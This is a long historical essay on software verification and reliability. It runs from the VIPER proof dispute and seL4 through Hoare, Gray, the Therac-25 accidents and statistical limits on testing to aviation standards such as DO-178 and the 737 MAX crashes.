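Charter Technologies, which the Ministry had licensed to sell VIPER technology, sued the Ministry over the claims made for the chip. In May 1991, with the proceedings under way, a minister told Parliament that VIPER was still the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work, and that the "debate among theoreticians" about proof should not undermine the achievement. He also admitted that none of the Ministry's own safety-critical systems used it (Hansard, 1991). The suit ended by early June without a ruling. Charter had gone into liquidation, and later that month an MP asked about representations from its liquidators (Hansard, 1991).

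*The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) treats the affair as evidence of a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. MacKenzie, a sociologist of science, later distinguished two meanings. A formal proof is a chain of steps that each follow a rule of logic, so a machine can check it. A rigorous argument is one that convinces competent mathematicians. According to *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996), formal proof rests on the authority of logic as a discipline, and rigorous argument on that of mathematics. Cohn meant formal proof, and by that standard VIPER's proof was clearly unfinished. The Ministry's defence makes sense only if "proof" means something closer to rigorous argument.

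This explains how people could argue about VIPER without disagreeing on what Cohn had done. It does less to excuse the advertising, since a railway engineer could not tell which meaning a brochure used. MacKenzie also warned verifiers to resist the commercial and regulatory temptation to claim certainty. VIPER's customers lost confidence in a product with no known faults, because its sellers had promised more than the proof covered.

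### What later proofs achieved, and what they cost

By 2009 the prediction that nobody would verify a substantial program had turned out to be wrong. A group at NICTA, an Australian research institute, had proved the correctness of seL4, a small kernel (the central part of an operating system). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools that other projects could reuse. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of the kernel. The group had to assume that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code were correct.

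The work also supplied some of the evidence that De Millo and colleagues had asked for in 1979, so the verifiers were no longer relying on testimonials. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and the proof revealed another 144. This is only one project, and more testing would surely have found some of those 144.

Xavier Leroy led the development in France of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. Its code, specification and proof came to about 42,000 lines and took around three person-years. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported testing compilers with randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of faults in other compilers, including the most widely used ones, and a few in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. In about six years of processor time, they found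 no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, reconsidered the dispute in light of such results. They agreed with De Millo and colleagues that proof is a social activity, but disagreed that this rules out machines. Proofs have traditionally served two purposes, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. A computer can do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. Mathematicians had also come to need this help. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, the reviewers worked on it for three years and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then began a project to have a computer check every step.

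Asperti and colleagues also reversed the usual argument that programs need verification because they crash. They noted that most programs work most of the time, even though they are long texts in a strict formal language. Programmers must therefore have ways to control that complexity, and the same methods should help people write long proofs. This makes verification seem more feasible, but it doesn't show how much labor it would take. At seL4's rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, even if the effort grew no faster than the length.

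Language models have made program proofs more practical because they can write long, tedious ones. De Millo and colleagues had mocked a proposal to employ teams of "grunt mathematicians" for the routine steps, and a model can now do much of that work. Hallucination is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow and the model can try again. People therefore have to trust only the checker, not the model. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* cautions that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, which usually include a working operating system and hardware. It presents verification as a way to raise assurance step by step rather than to reach perfection.

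### Deciding what to prove

Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to choose the specification. At the 2021 event, someone recalled a talk in which Hoare proved that a program sorted a list of numbers correctly. Hoare then pointed out that a program that output only zeros would also have met the specification, which required the output to be in order but not to contain the numbers from the input. Bill reports that Lipton told of a specification that every possible program would have satisfied. In the bill-splitting example, if the specification didn't require `rest` to be less than `people`, a program could charge everyone nothing and leave the whole bill as the remainder.

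A machine can't catch such an omission unless someone has told it what was wanted. This is also why success in mathematics transfers only partly to ordinary software. One of Bill's commenters noted that the Kepler conjecture is short enough for a person to check that the computer has proved the right statement, and that it doesn't change during the work. The requirements for a business program fill volumes and change every month. Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving—Again*, still based the argument on the claim that what it means for a real system to be correct is "terribly complex". Correctness is even harder to define for an agent asked to deal with someone's email.

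The critics underestimated what people could prove, but they were largely right that most customers would buy software without proofs. Proof became practical for components such as kernels and compilers, which are fairly small and have a clear purpose, and which so many other programs depend on that an error in them can cause widespread problems. Companies sold most other software without it. Hoare, who had done as much as anyone to promote program proofs, later admitted that programs had grown far beyond what formal methods could comfortably handle, yet "the world just does not suffer significantly" from the problems those methods were meant to solve.

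## 1984 to 2000: why programs full of bugs seldom failed

Hoare had admitted that the world suffered little from unproved software, and in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) he tried to explain why. He started from a crude estimate that professionally written programs reach customers with one to ten errors in every thousand lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines contains 1,000 to 10,000 errors, any of which could in principle have spectacular effects. Yet aircraft flew with millions of lines of code, and telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions, which engineers changed thousands of times a year.

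Hoare answered that programmers had adopted the habits of other engineers, namely careful management, severe testing, steady correction of products already in use, and generous safety margins. Theory had helped indirectly, for example by leading to programming languages whose compilers reject many mistakes, such as an attempt to multiply a number by a name.

### Counting the deaths

Part of Hoare's evidence was a count of deaths by MacKenzie, the sociologist who wrote about VIPER. In Hoare's version, several thousand deaths had come from dependence on computers and only "ten or so" from errors in software, mostly wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, gives different figures for accidents worldwide up to the end of 1992:

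| Main cause | Deaths | Largest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physical faults, mostly suspected radio interference | 48 | 22 in crashes of US military helicopters; 20 on the British warship *Sheffield* |
| Software error | 30 | 28 American soldiers in a missile attack; 2 patients overdosed by the Therac-25 radiation machine |
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" | 290 and 269 on two airliners shot down; 257 in an air crash in Antarctica |
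| Too little information | 9 | |

MacKenzie gives the total as 1,100 ± 1,000, because a stricter definition would remove most of the cases and unreported accidents might almost double the number. Hoare's total was therefore too high and his figure for software too low. He may have used an earlier version of the count. *Dependability Then and Now* (Stavridou, 2002) lists a talk, with the same title as Hoare's paper, that he gave in March 1994 in Edinburgh, where MacKenzie worked.

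The broader point still holds after the correction, since traffic accidents killed 4,274 people in the United Kingdom in 1992 alone. But the small figure for software depends on how MacKenzie classified the cases. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computer system was correctly tracking the aircraft as climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. The ship's large display could not show altitude as it changed. MacKenzie classified this as a problem of interaction between crew and computer, though a different design might have prevented it. Software errors also leave no trace in wreckage, so investigators can miss them. And MacKenzie had no figures for the hours people spent flying in computerised aircraft or working near robots, so the count cannot show how risky such activities were.

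### Checking how programmers work

Hoare gave managers much of the credit for reliable software. They had learned to end each stage, from planning to the evaluation of test results, with a review at which designers had to persuade experienced colleagues that their decisions were right. If the reviewers were not satisfied, the designers reworked the design and presented it again, and management knew at once that delivery would be delayed by as long as that took. Hoare thought the specification review was the most valuable, since finding a single error there could justify the whole effort.

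Hoare accepted Dijkstra's remark that testing cannot show the absence of bugs, but thought it missed what tests are for. A factory tests its products to check the production line. If an item fails, engineers have to find and correct the fault in the line as well as mend the item. Hoare wanted programming teams to use tests in the same way. They should design the tests before writing the program, produce far more than they will have time to run, and choose among them at random at the last minute, so that nobody can shape the program to fit. If the program then passes every test the first time, the methods that produced it are probably sound, which gives some confidence even in the parts that no test reached.

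The argument addresses the problem of huge numbers of inputs better than adding more tests would. But it describes an ideal. Hoare gives no figures for how many teams worked this way, and he conceded that a very common response to a failed test was to correct the error and get on with the job.

### Faults that almost never matter

Correcting errors one at a time seemed to work for programs, even though it ought to achieve little. Hoare compared it to swatting the mosquitoes that bite and leaving the swamp alone. He suggested that it might work because there are two kinds of mosquito. A vicious kind bites at once, so people soon kill it, and a much more numerous gentle kind hardly ever bites.

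Programs full of bugs seldom fail because users of even a very general program do much the same things every day, so they follow only a tiny proportion of the possible paths through the code. When customers receive a new version, they find nearly all the errors on those paths the first few times they run their existing work. After the makers correct these errors, reports of new ones fall to a low and almost constant rate. Customers also learn to avoid errors, because that is often quicker than reporting them.

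Hoare then estimated how many faults remain. Analysis of a typical late error often suggested that, even if nobody corrected it, the circumstances that triggered it would not arise again for 5,000 years. Suppose customers discover 100 such errors a year. If each appears once in 5,000 years, there must be about 500,000 of them (100 × 5,000). Correcting every error that appears would remove only about 18% of them in 1,000 years, since discoveries slow down as the faults become fewer, and even this assumes that no correction introduces a new error. Hoare concluded that, after a certain stage, both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving such errors alone.

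He named no source for the 5,000 years, but the figure matches one from Edward Adams of IBM, who in 1984 published an analysis of faults in the company's large systems. Adams had unusually good data. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that most collections of reported faults do not record how much people used the software, but IBM had a record because it charged by machine usage. Adams found that more than 60% of the faults were so rare that a machine would have to run for well over a thousand years on average, and in many cases about 5,000, to encounter a particular one. Most of the problems came from a relatively small number of frequent faults, which were found early.

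How often each fault causes a failure matters more than how many faults there are. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years does as much good as removing a thousand that each cause one every 5,000 years. Since removing a rare fault does little good and corrections can introduce new errors, Adams advised typical users of long-used software to install a correction only after the fault had affected them. Testers could not have found most of the rare faults anyway. According to Ladkin (2005), the best statistical testing finds faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation, or about 11 years. Faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years are more than 400 times rarer than that.

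Hoare's calculation works only if 5,000 years is the time until any customer meets the fault again, but Adams measured time in hours of running. If a fault appears once in 5,000 years of running on one machine, and 1,000 customers run the program continuously, one of them will meet it about every five years. A hundred discoveries a year would then imply only 500 faults, and correcting them as they appeared would remove a fifth in little more than a year. The supplier's position is therefore much less hopeless than it would be with Hoare's half a million. Each customer is still safe enough, because 500 such faults would make a given machine fail about once in ten years.

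In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield proved a version of this argument for any mixture of common and rare faults. Suppose a fault causes λ failures a year on average. The chance that it has caused none after t years of use is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If makers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, the fault's expected failure rate after t years is λ × e^(−λt) a year. This is small when λ is large, because the makers have almost certainly removed the fault by then, and also when λ is tiny, because the fault seldom causes a failure. The rate is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), so the expected total for N faults is at most N/(et) failures a year.

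For a program with 1,000 faults and 1,000 years of combined use, the limit is about 0.37 failures per year of running, or one every 2.7 years. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how rare each fault is, and doubling the use halves the limit. Records from a telephone switch were broadly consistent with the theory, and the switch was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the limit implied. The theory assumes a finite number of faults. If a program had infinitely many faults, each infinitely rare, correcting those that appeared would not change the failure rate.

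### Spare capacity and restarts

Hoare's remaining explanation was over-engineering. A civil engineer calculates the worst load on a beam and then, if the money allows, builds the beam to bear at least twice that. Programmers could do something similar once memory and processors became cheap. They avoided clever tricks that saved space but made mistakes more likely, reserved more memory than any record could need, and checked again for situations that other code had already ruled out. Partly for this reason, less than 20% of the code in a large system ran during normal testing and operation.

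Telephone exchanges also ran programs called audits, which searched the system's tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. In one embedded system, audits raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. An audit might lose an occasional call, which nobody noticed, but Hoare warned against using the same method in air traffic control. If all else failed, the exchange restarted so quickly that the interruption was visible only in its log. Kuhn (1997), who studied failures in the American public telephone network, found that human intervention was also one key to its reliability. The software failures serious enough to be recorded affected an average of 118,000 customers for about two hours.

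Restarting a program after a software fault often works, even though the fault is still there. Gray (1985) explained why in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* Gray worked for Tandem Computers, which made machines for customers that could not tolerate stoppages, and examined seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 systems. Conventional systems stopped every week or two. Tandem's stopped about once every eight years according to the reports, or once every four years after allowing for unreported failures.

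Tandem supplied about four million lines of code. Gray guessed that one fault per thousand lines remained after all reviews and tests, or about 4,000 faults, yet software stopped a system only about once in 50 years. Much of this reliability came from the design. Engineers divided the software into separate processes that checked their own inputs, data and results. If a process found an error, it stopped at once, before the error could spread, and a second copy took over on another processor.

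The second copy contained the same faults, so it could help only if they did not cause the same failure again. Gray believed they usually would not. He used the name Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's simple, solid model of the atom, for a fault that causes a failure every time. Testers and early users find these easily. He thought the faults that remain in a mature product are mostly transient ones, or Heisenbugs, and that the coincidence that triggers one has usually passed by the time the second copy tries again.

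Gray tested this on several dozen systems, using the logs of the spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. Of 132 software faults, only one stopped the second copy as well. He also cited a study of MVS, an IBM operating system, in which recovery routines covered about 90% of software faults and kept the system running in 76% of those cases. Recovery therefore succeeded for about two-thirds of all software faults, well below the spooler's rate but still very useful.

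In 2000 Subhachandra Chandra and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan reached a very different result. They studied serious faults in three open-source products, whose code and bug reports anyone can read:

| Product | Faults studied | Repeatable | Depend on a lasting condition, such as a full disk | Transient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, a web server | 50 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| GNOME, a desktop environment | 45 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
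| MySQL, a database | 44 | 38 | 4 | 2 |

Only 5% to 14% of the faults in each product were transient. Most caused a failure every time, so a plain retry would have repeated it. One, for example, crashed Apache whenever someone submitted a very long web address.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. A log records every failure, while Chandra and Chen counted each distinct fault once. Suppose a program has nine repeatable faults, each of which users learn to avoid after one failure, and one transient fault that causes a failure every week. After a year, the log contains nine failures from repeatable faults and 52 from the transient one, although nine in ten faults are repeatable. Bug reports underrepresent transient faults, because people tend not to report failures they cannot reproduce.

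The products differed too. Tandem tested its software more heavily than most makers did, which would have removed mainly repeatable faults, while open-source programmers kept adding features that brought new faults. Retries also differed between the two studies. Chandra and Chen assumed that the recovered program had exactly the same data and received exactly the same request. Tandem's second copy often started from slightly different data, or did not have to repeat the task. Lee and Iyer found in 1993 that paired processes in Tandem's operating system recovered from 82% of software faults. Chandra and Chen recalculated this under their stricter assumptions and got 29%.

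Gray's figure is therefore good evidence that retrying worked on a mature, well-tested system built for it, but it comes from a single program's log and so can hardly establish that most faults in ordinary software are transient. For users, however, the frequency of failures matters more than the number of faults, so a method that deals with the most common failures can be valuable even if it works against few faults.

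### What the explanations depend on

Each of these explanations relies on conditions that ordinary commercial software often met. Unless a new kind of software meets them too, the record of older programs is no reason to expect that it will seldom fail.

For a program to keep failing rarely, people must go on using it in much the same way. If they start using it differently, they can trigger bugs that earlier use didn't expose. Bishop and Bloomfield treat a new kind of use as having no operating history, however many years the program has run. The telephone switch became less reliable after long service, apparently because engineers were installing it at sites with different configurations.

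The 28 soldiers in MacKenzie's count died after a change of this sort. The Patriot air defence system counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. Converting the count to seconds therefore gave a result about 0.0001% too small. Engineers adapting the system from aircraft to faster missiles made the conversion more accurate but missed one place in the program. As a result, two parts of the program used times that differed by an amount that grew until someone restarted the system. The army knew of the problem and had warned users against "very long run times", but officials presumed that nobody would run the system long enough for it to fail. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and the error had reached about a third of a second. The system lost track of an incoming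 Scud missile and did not fire. A restart, which took at most 90 seconds, would have cleared the error, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

Someone must also notice each failure and trace it to its cause. If makers need to see d failures before they can correct a fault, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit becomes d times higher, and if nobody notices the failures, the program does not improve with use. Wrong answers are harder to notice than crashes because they may look right. In 1982 a hospital in Staffordshire, England, introduced a program to plan a form of radiotherapy. Staff kept entering a correction for distance by hand, without realising that the program already made it. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation before the hospital installed a new planning system in 1991 and discovered the mistake. Radiotherapy often fails even when staff do everything correctly,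 so the extra deaths, probably "in the tens", did not stand out. Thomas and Thimbleby, in a lecture for Gresham College (2018), pointed out that preventable errors in hospitals are easy to overlook or disguise because they usually happen to people who are already ill.

Retrying works only when an action is safe to repeat. Suppose a bank's program takes £100 from one account and stops before adding it to another. Running it again would take a second £100. Gray's solution was the transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. After a failure, the system undoes the unfinished transaction, which restores both balances, and starts again from the customer's request. It also numbers its messages so that it can recognise duplicates. These methods work for records that the system controls, but they cannot undo a dose that a radiation machine has already given a patient, and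 a retry would add another.

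## From 1985: safety-critical software is judged by how it was made

The Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, often stopped with an unexplained code, and its operators were used to pressing a key to resume the treatment. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. In at least three of those cases, the operator had pressed the key and fired the beam again.

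Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Its makers cannot leave users to discover the remaining faults, so they need good evidence before release that it will almost never fail. Testing turned out to be unable to provide that evidence for the most dangerous uses, so regulators relied instead on rules for developing the software.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold eleven Therac-25 machines to hospitals in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-rays needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because a target and a filter stood between the beam and the patient and absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the beam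 was set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, the patient received the strong beam with no filter.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that prevented this regardless of what the software did. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on the program instead. One person had written it over several years, partly from older routines. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) and gave no justification.

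On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons, then moved the cursor back and corrected the letter, all in less than eight seconds. Meanwhile the program was setting the magnets that steer the beam, and it checked for edits only while setting the first one. The turntable therefore moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who died five months later, should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000.

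The machine had treated more than 500 patients in Tyler before the first accident. Afterward, AECL's engineers ran it for a day and could not reproduce the error. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will, which took practice because they had to type quickly.

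The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program kept adding one to a counter and checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at one of those moments. Leveson and Turner report that the patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to the overdose, which would add a third death to the two that MacKenzie attributed to the Therac-25.

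The Therac-20 had the same timing fault as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, and a physicist eventually traced this to the students' unusual ways of correcting entries. The fault had injured nobody on the Therac-20 because the separate circuits stopped the beam. A program with a good record in one machine can therefore be deadly in another.

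AECL had missed earlier warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Relying on this claim, staff at Yakima did not recognise an earlier patient's burns as an overdose. Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing one bug at a time does not make a system safe, because "There is always another software bug." The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually required protection that did not depend on the software, including a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

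### How long a test would have to run

Aviation had a better reason for requiring very low failure rates. Regulators required that no failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains how to turn this requirement into a failure rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about 10⁷ hours in total. If each of ten subsystems has ten possible catastrophic failures, each of those hundred failures can have a rate of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

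If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is again e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, testers need a run so long that a program with exactly that rate would get through it only 1% of the time:

    e^(−t × 10⁻⁹) = 0.01
    t = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours

This is about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 525 years, and the testers would have to start again after a failure or a change to the program.

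In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that no known method avoids this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether engineers could instead fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs had reduced a program's failures from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

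Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and testers can try ten a second, they could expect to see a failure this rare within 16 days. A flight control program already receives ten or more inputs every second, so faster testing would save little time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how confident a reasonable person should be in a program after a test without failures. If the person starts with no opinion about the program, and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion more would require a billion hours of testing. Someone who already strongly believed the program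 was reliable could test for less time, but that belief would itself need evidence.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the calculation is too generous because programs do not fail at a constant rate. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Similarly, the program with the Yakima counter behaved correctly 255 times before it skipped the check. This is a good objection to treating hours of past operation as a guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that a shorter test would be enough.

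Tests can support more modest claims. According to Rushby, engineers can measure failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ if they choose test inputs at random with the same frequencies as in real use. By the same formula, 99% confidence that a system fails at most once per 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. That is practical for an emergency system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, because each test is one simulated emergency. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors could never assume a figure better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. If a plant needed a lower figure, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

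### Why several versions did not solve the problem

Another proposal was to have separate teams write the same program and let the majority decide. With three versions, two failures on the same input are enough to defeat the vote. If each version fails once in 1,000 inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a million. This rate is roughly proportional to the square of each version's failure rate, so halving each version's failure rate would cut it to about a quarter.

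Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as seven in 10,000 inputs. If two versions with that failure rate failed independently, they would fail together about once in two million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

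Even if programmers don't copy each other, their versions can fail together more often than independent failures would, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of those and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is then 0.0007, the same as in the experiment. Two versions fail together on a hard input with probability 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.0049, which is about 49 in a million across all inputs. That is 100 times the rate for independent failures.

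The result concerns one problem, and supporters of the method attacked it. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) complained that critics had described the work inaccurately, and insisted that claims of ultra-high reliability for the method were still "unproven hypotheses". In 1997 Les Hatton used the experiment's data to calculate that a majority vote among three versions would be, on average, five to nine times as reliable as a single version. This is a worthwhile improvement, but far too small to turn 10⁻⁴ into 10⁻⁹.

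Butler and Finelli showed why more experiments would not help. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher. To establish that joint failures are rare enough, they would need the same impossibly long test as before.

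Rushby reports that engineers have largely abandoned this approach for critical systems, though they often add a deliberately simple program to monitor a complex one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how interest in multiple versions has revived because language models can write them cheaply. Developers now also try voting among agents.

### Standards for the process

Regulators still had to decide which software to allow on aircraft. The main standard for aviation software is DO-178, which the American body RTCA publishes. The 1985 edition, DO-178A, set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no available method produced reliable enough figures. DO-178C, the 2011 edition, still warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

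The level depends on the worst that could happen if the software fails. Rushby gives these requirements for the 1992 edition, DO-178B:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the aircraft system, per flight hour | Objectives for the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |

Level D has 28 objectives. They concern matters such as whether the developers have tested the program against its requirements.

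Level A's stricter process requires more thorough testing than Level B's. Suppose a program should raise the panels that slow an aircraft after landing only when the left and right wheels both carry weight. At Level B, developers could test it once with weight on both sides and once with weight on neither. A program that mistakenly used "or" instead of "and" would pass both tests. At Level A, developers must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, so they have to test with weight on only one side, which exposes the mistake.

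IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, is based on a similar idea. It has four safety integrity levels, and developers must use more demanding practices at higher levels. The strictest level, for a safety function that works continuously, allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. IEC 61508 gives statistics a larger role than DO-178 does. It recommends testing with realistic random inputs, and an advisory annex lists how much failure-free operation would support each level. For the strictest level at 99% confidence, the annex gives 4.6 billion hours. Few products could accumulate that many hours before release, so developers depend mainly on the recommended practices.

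The principle of demanding more care where failure would do more harm has spread beyond ordinary code. IFIP WG 10.4, an international research group on dependable computing, recommends it for AI in aviation, cars and infrastructure, where regulators are working out rules for machine-learned components.

Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that such standards set a very low failure rate and then accept software on evidence that cannot establish it. Even a perfect record proves little about a method if the record is short. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten programs, and all ten were as reliable as required. Someone who began with no opinion of the method should put the chance that the next program will fall short of the requirement at 1 in 12. After n successes the chance is 1/(n + 2), assuming the next program is like the previous ones.

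Rushby was equally puzzled by the steps between levels. Nobody had explained why meeting eight more objectives should reduce the failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, or why meeting one more should reduce it to 10⁻⁹. Rushby's answer, developed from an idea of Littlewood's, is that a careful process is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a particular failure rate. If an assessor believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a program has any faults, the chance that it fails on a given occasion cannot be higher than that.

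This belief is most useful when a simple program monitors a complex one. If the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands, and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in ten million. Assessors may multiply these two numbers, but not the failure rates of two versions. The argument gives process evidence a clear purpose, but the figure of one in 1,000 is still someone's judgement.

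The best reply to the critics is aviation's safety record. Daniels and Tudor counted 27,012 commercial jets in service and found that, in almost 30 years of using DO-178B and its successor, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software failed to implement its requirements correctly. They therefore considered the situation better than Littlewood and Strigini had feared. Tudor's company sells tools for formal verification, which the article recommends, but that doesn't affect the safety record.

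The record is strong evidence that aviation's safety system works as a whole, but weaker evidence for the standard itself, because pilots, backup systems and cautious changes to proven designs also prevent accidents. It also doesn't confirm that any particular program meets 10⁻⁹. Those 27,012 jets would fly about 81 million hours a year if each flew 3,000. Even if they all carried the same program, it would need 57 years without a failure to reach 4.6 billion hours.

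### The Boeing 737 MAX

The record also depends on the words "implement its requirements correctly". Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings. Daniels and Tudor do not count either crash as a failure to implement requirements. They say MCAS did what its requirements specified, and that those requirements caused it to apply full nose-down trim after the sensor failed.

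This distinction is useful for judging programmers but not for protecting passengers. Tests and formal proofs based on these requirements would have succeeded, and three separate teams working from them would have written three versions with the same dangerous behaviour. A certificate, like the proofs that De Millo and colleagues criticised, cannot show that a specification matches what people need.

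The same problem contributed to a 1993 accident in which an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its program required weight on both sides of the landing gear before deploying the panels and reverse thrust. The two sides did not register weight at the same time, so deployment was delayed. The stricter Level A tests would have confirmed that the program applied this rule correctly. Rushby considers wrong requirements the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, and Leveson and Turner noted that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors.

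The standards therefore seem to be good at ensuring that a program matches its requirements, which is what they directly control. They work less well when engineers have misunderstood the situations in which the program will run. Engineers can reduce this risk with a backup that depends on different information, such as the separate sensor for the turntable's position that the FDA required on the Therac-25.

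### How far to believe a safety claim

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after 20 years and thought it still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether it could detect wrong answers. Requirements had also become stricter. The reactor protection system at Sizewell B in England had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a proposed British reactor needed 10⁻⁹.

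They were most disappointed by how little anyone had learned from experience. Users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what a level proved about a finished system. Nobody was systematically recording, for example, how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. They had shown how much evidence a claim needs, and the amount engineers can collect depends on the system. The argument continued in 2025 in a mailing-list discussion titled *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*. Ladkin wrote that Littlewood and Strigini had ruled out statistical evidence before release for all but the lowest level of IEC 61508. Jones replied that they had shown only that collecting it takes a lot of work. Jones is right about the mathematics, but for the highest levels the work would take longer than any product's life.

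In June 2025 Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, turned to the chance that a safety analysis is simply wrong. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, as their makers claim, but 10% are much worse and have one in 100. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to:

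    0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The risk is about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Making the claim ten times stronger would hardly change the risk. Strigini's percentages are invented, so this is not an estimate of the danger of flying. But the calculation shows why a regulator should care about the quality of the argument as well as the number it produces.

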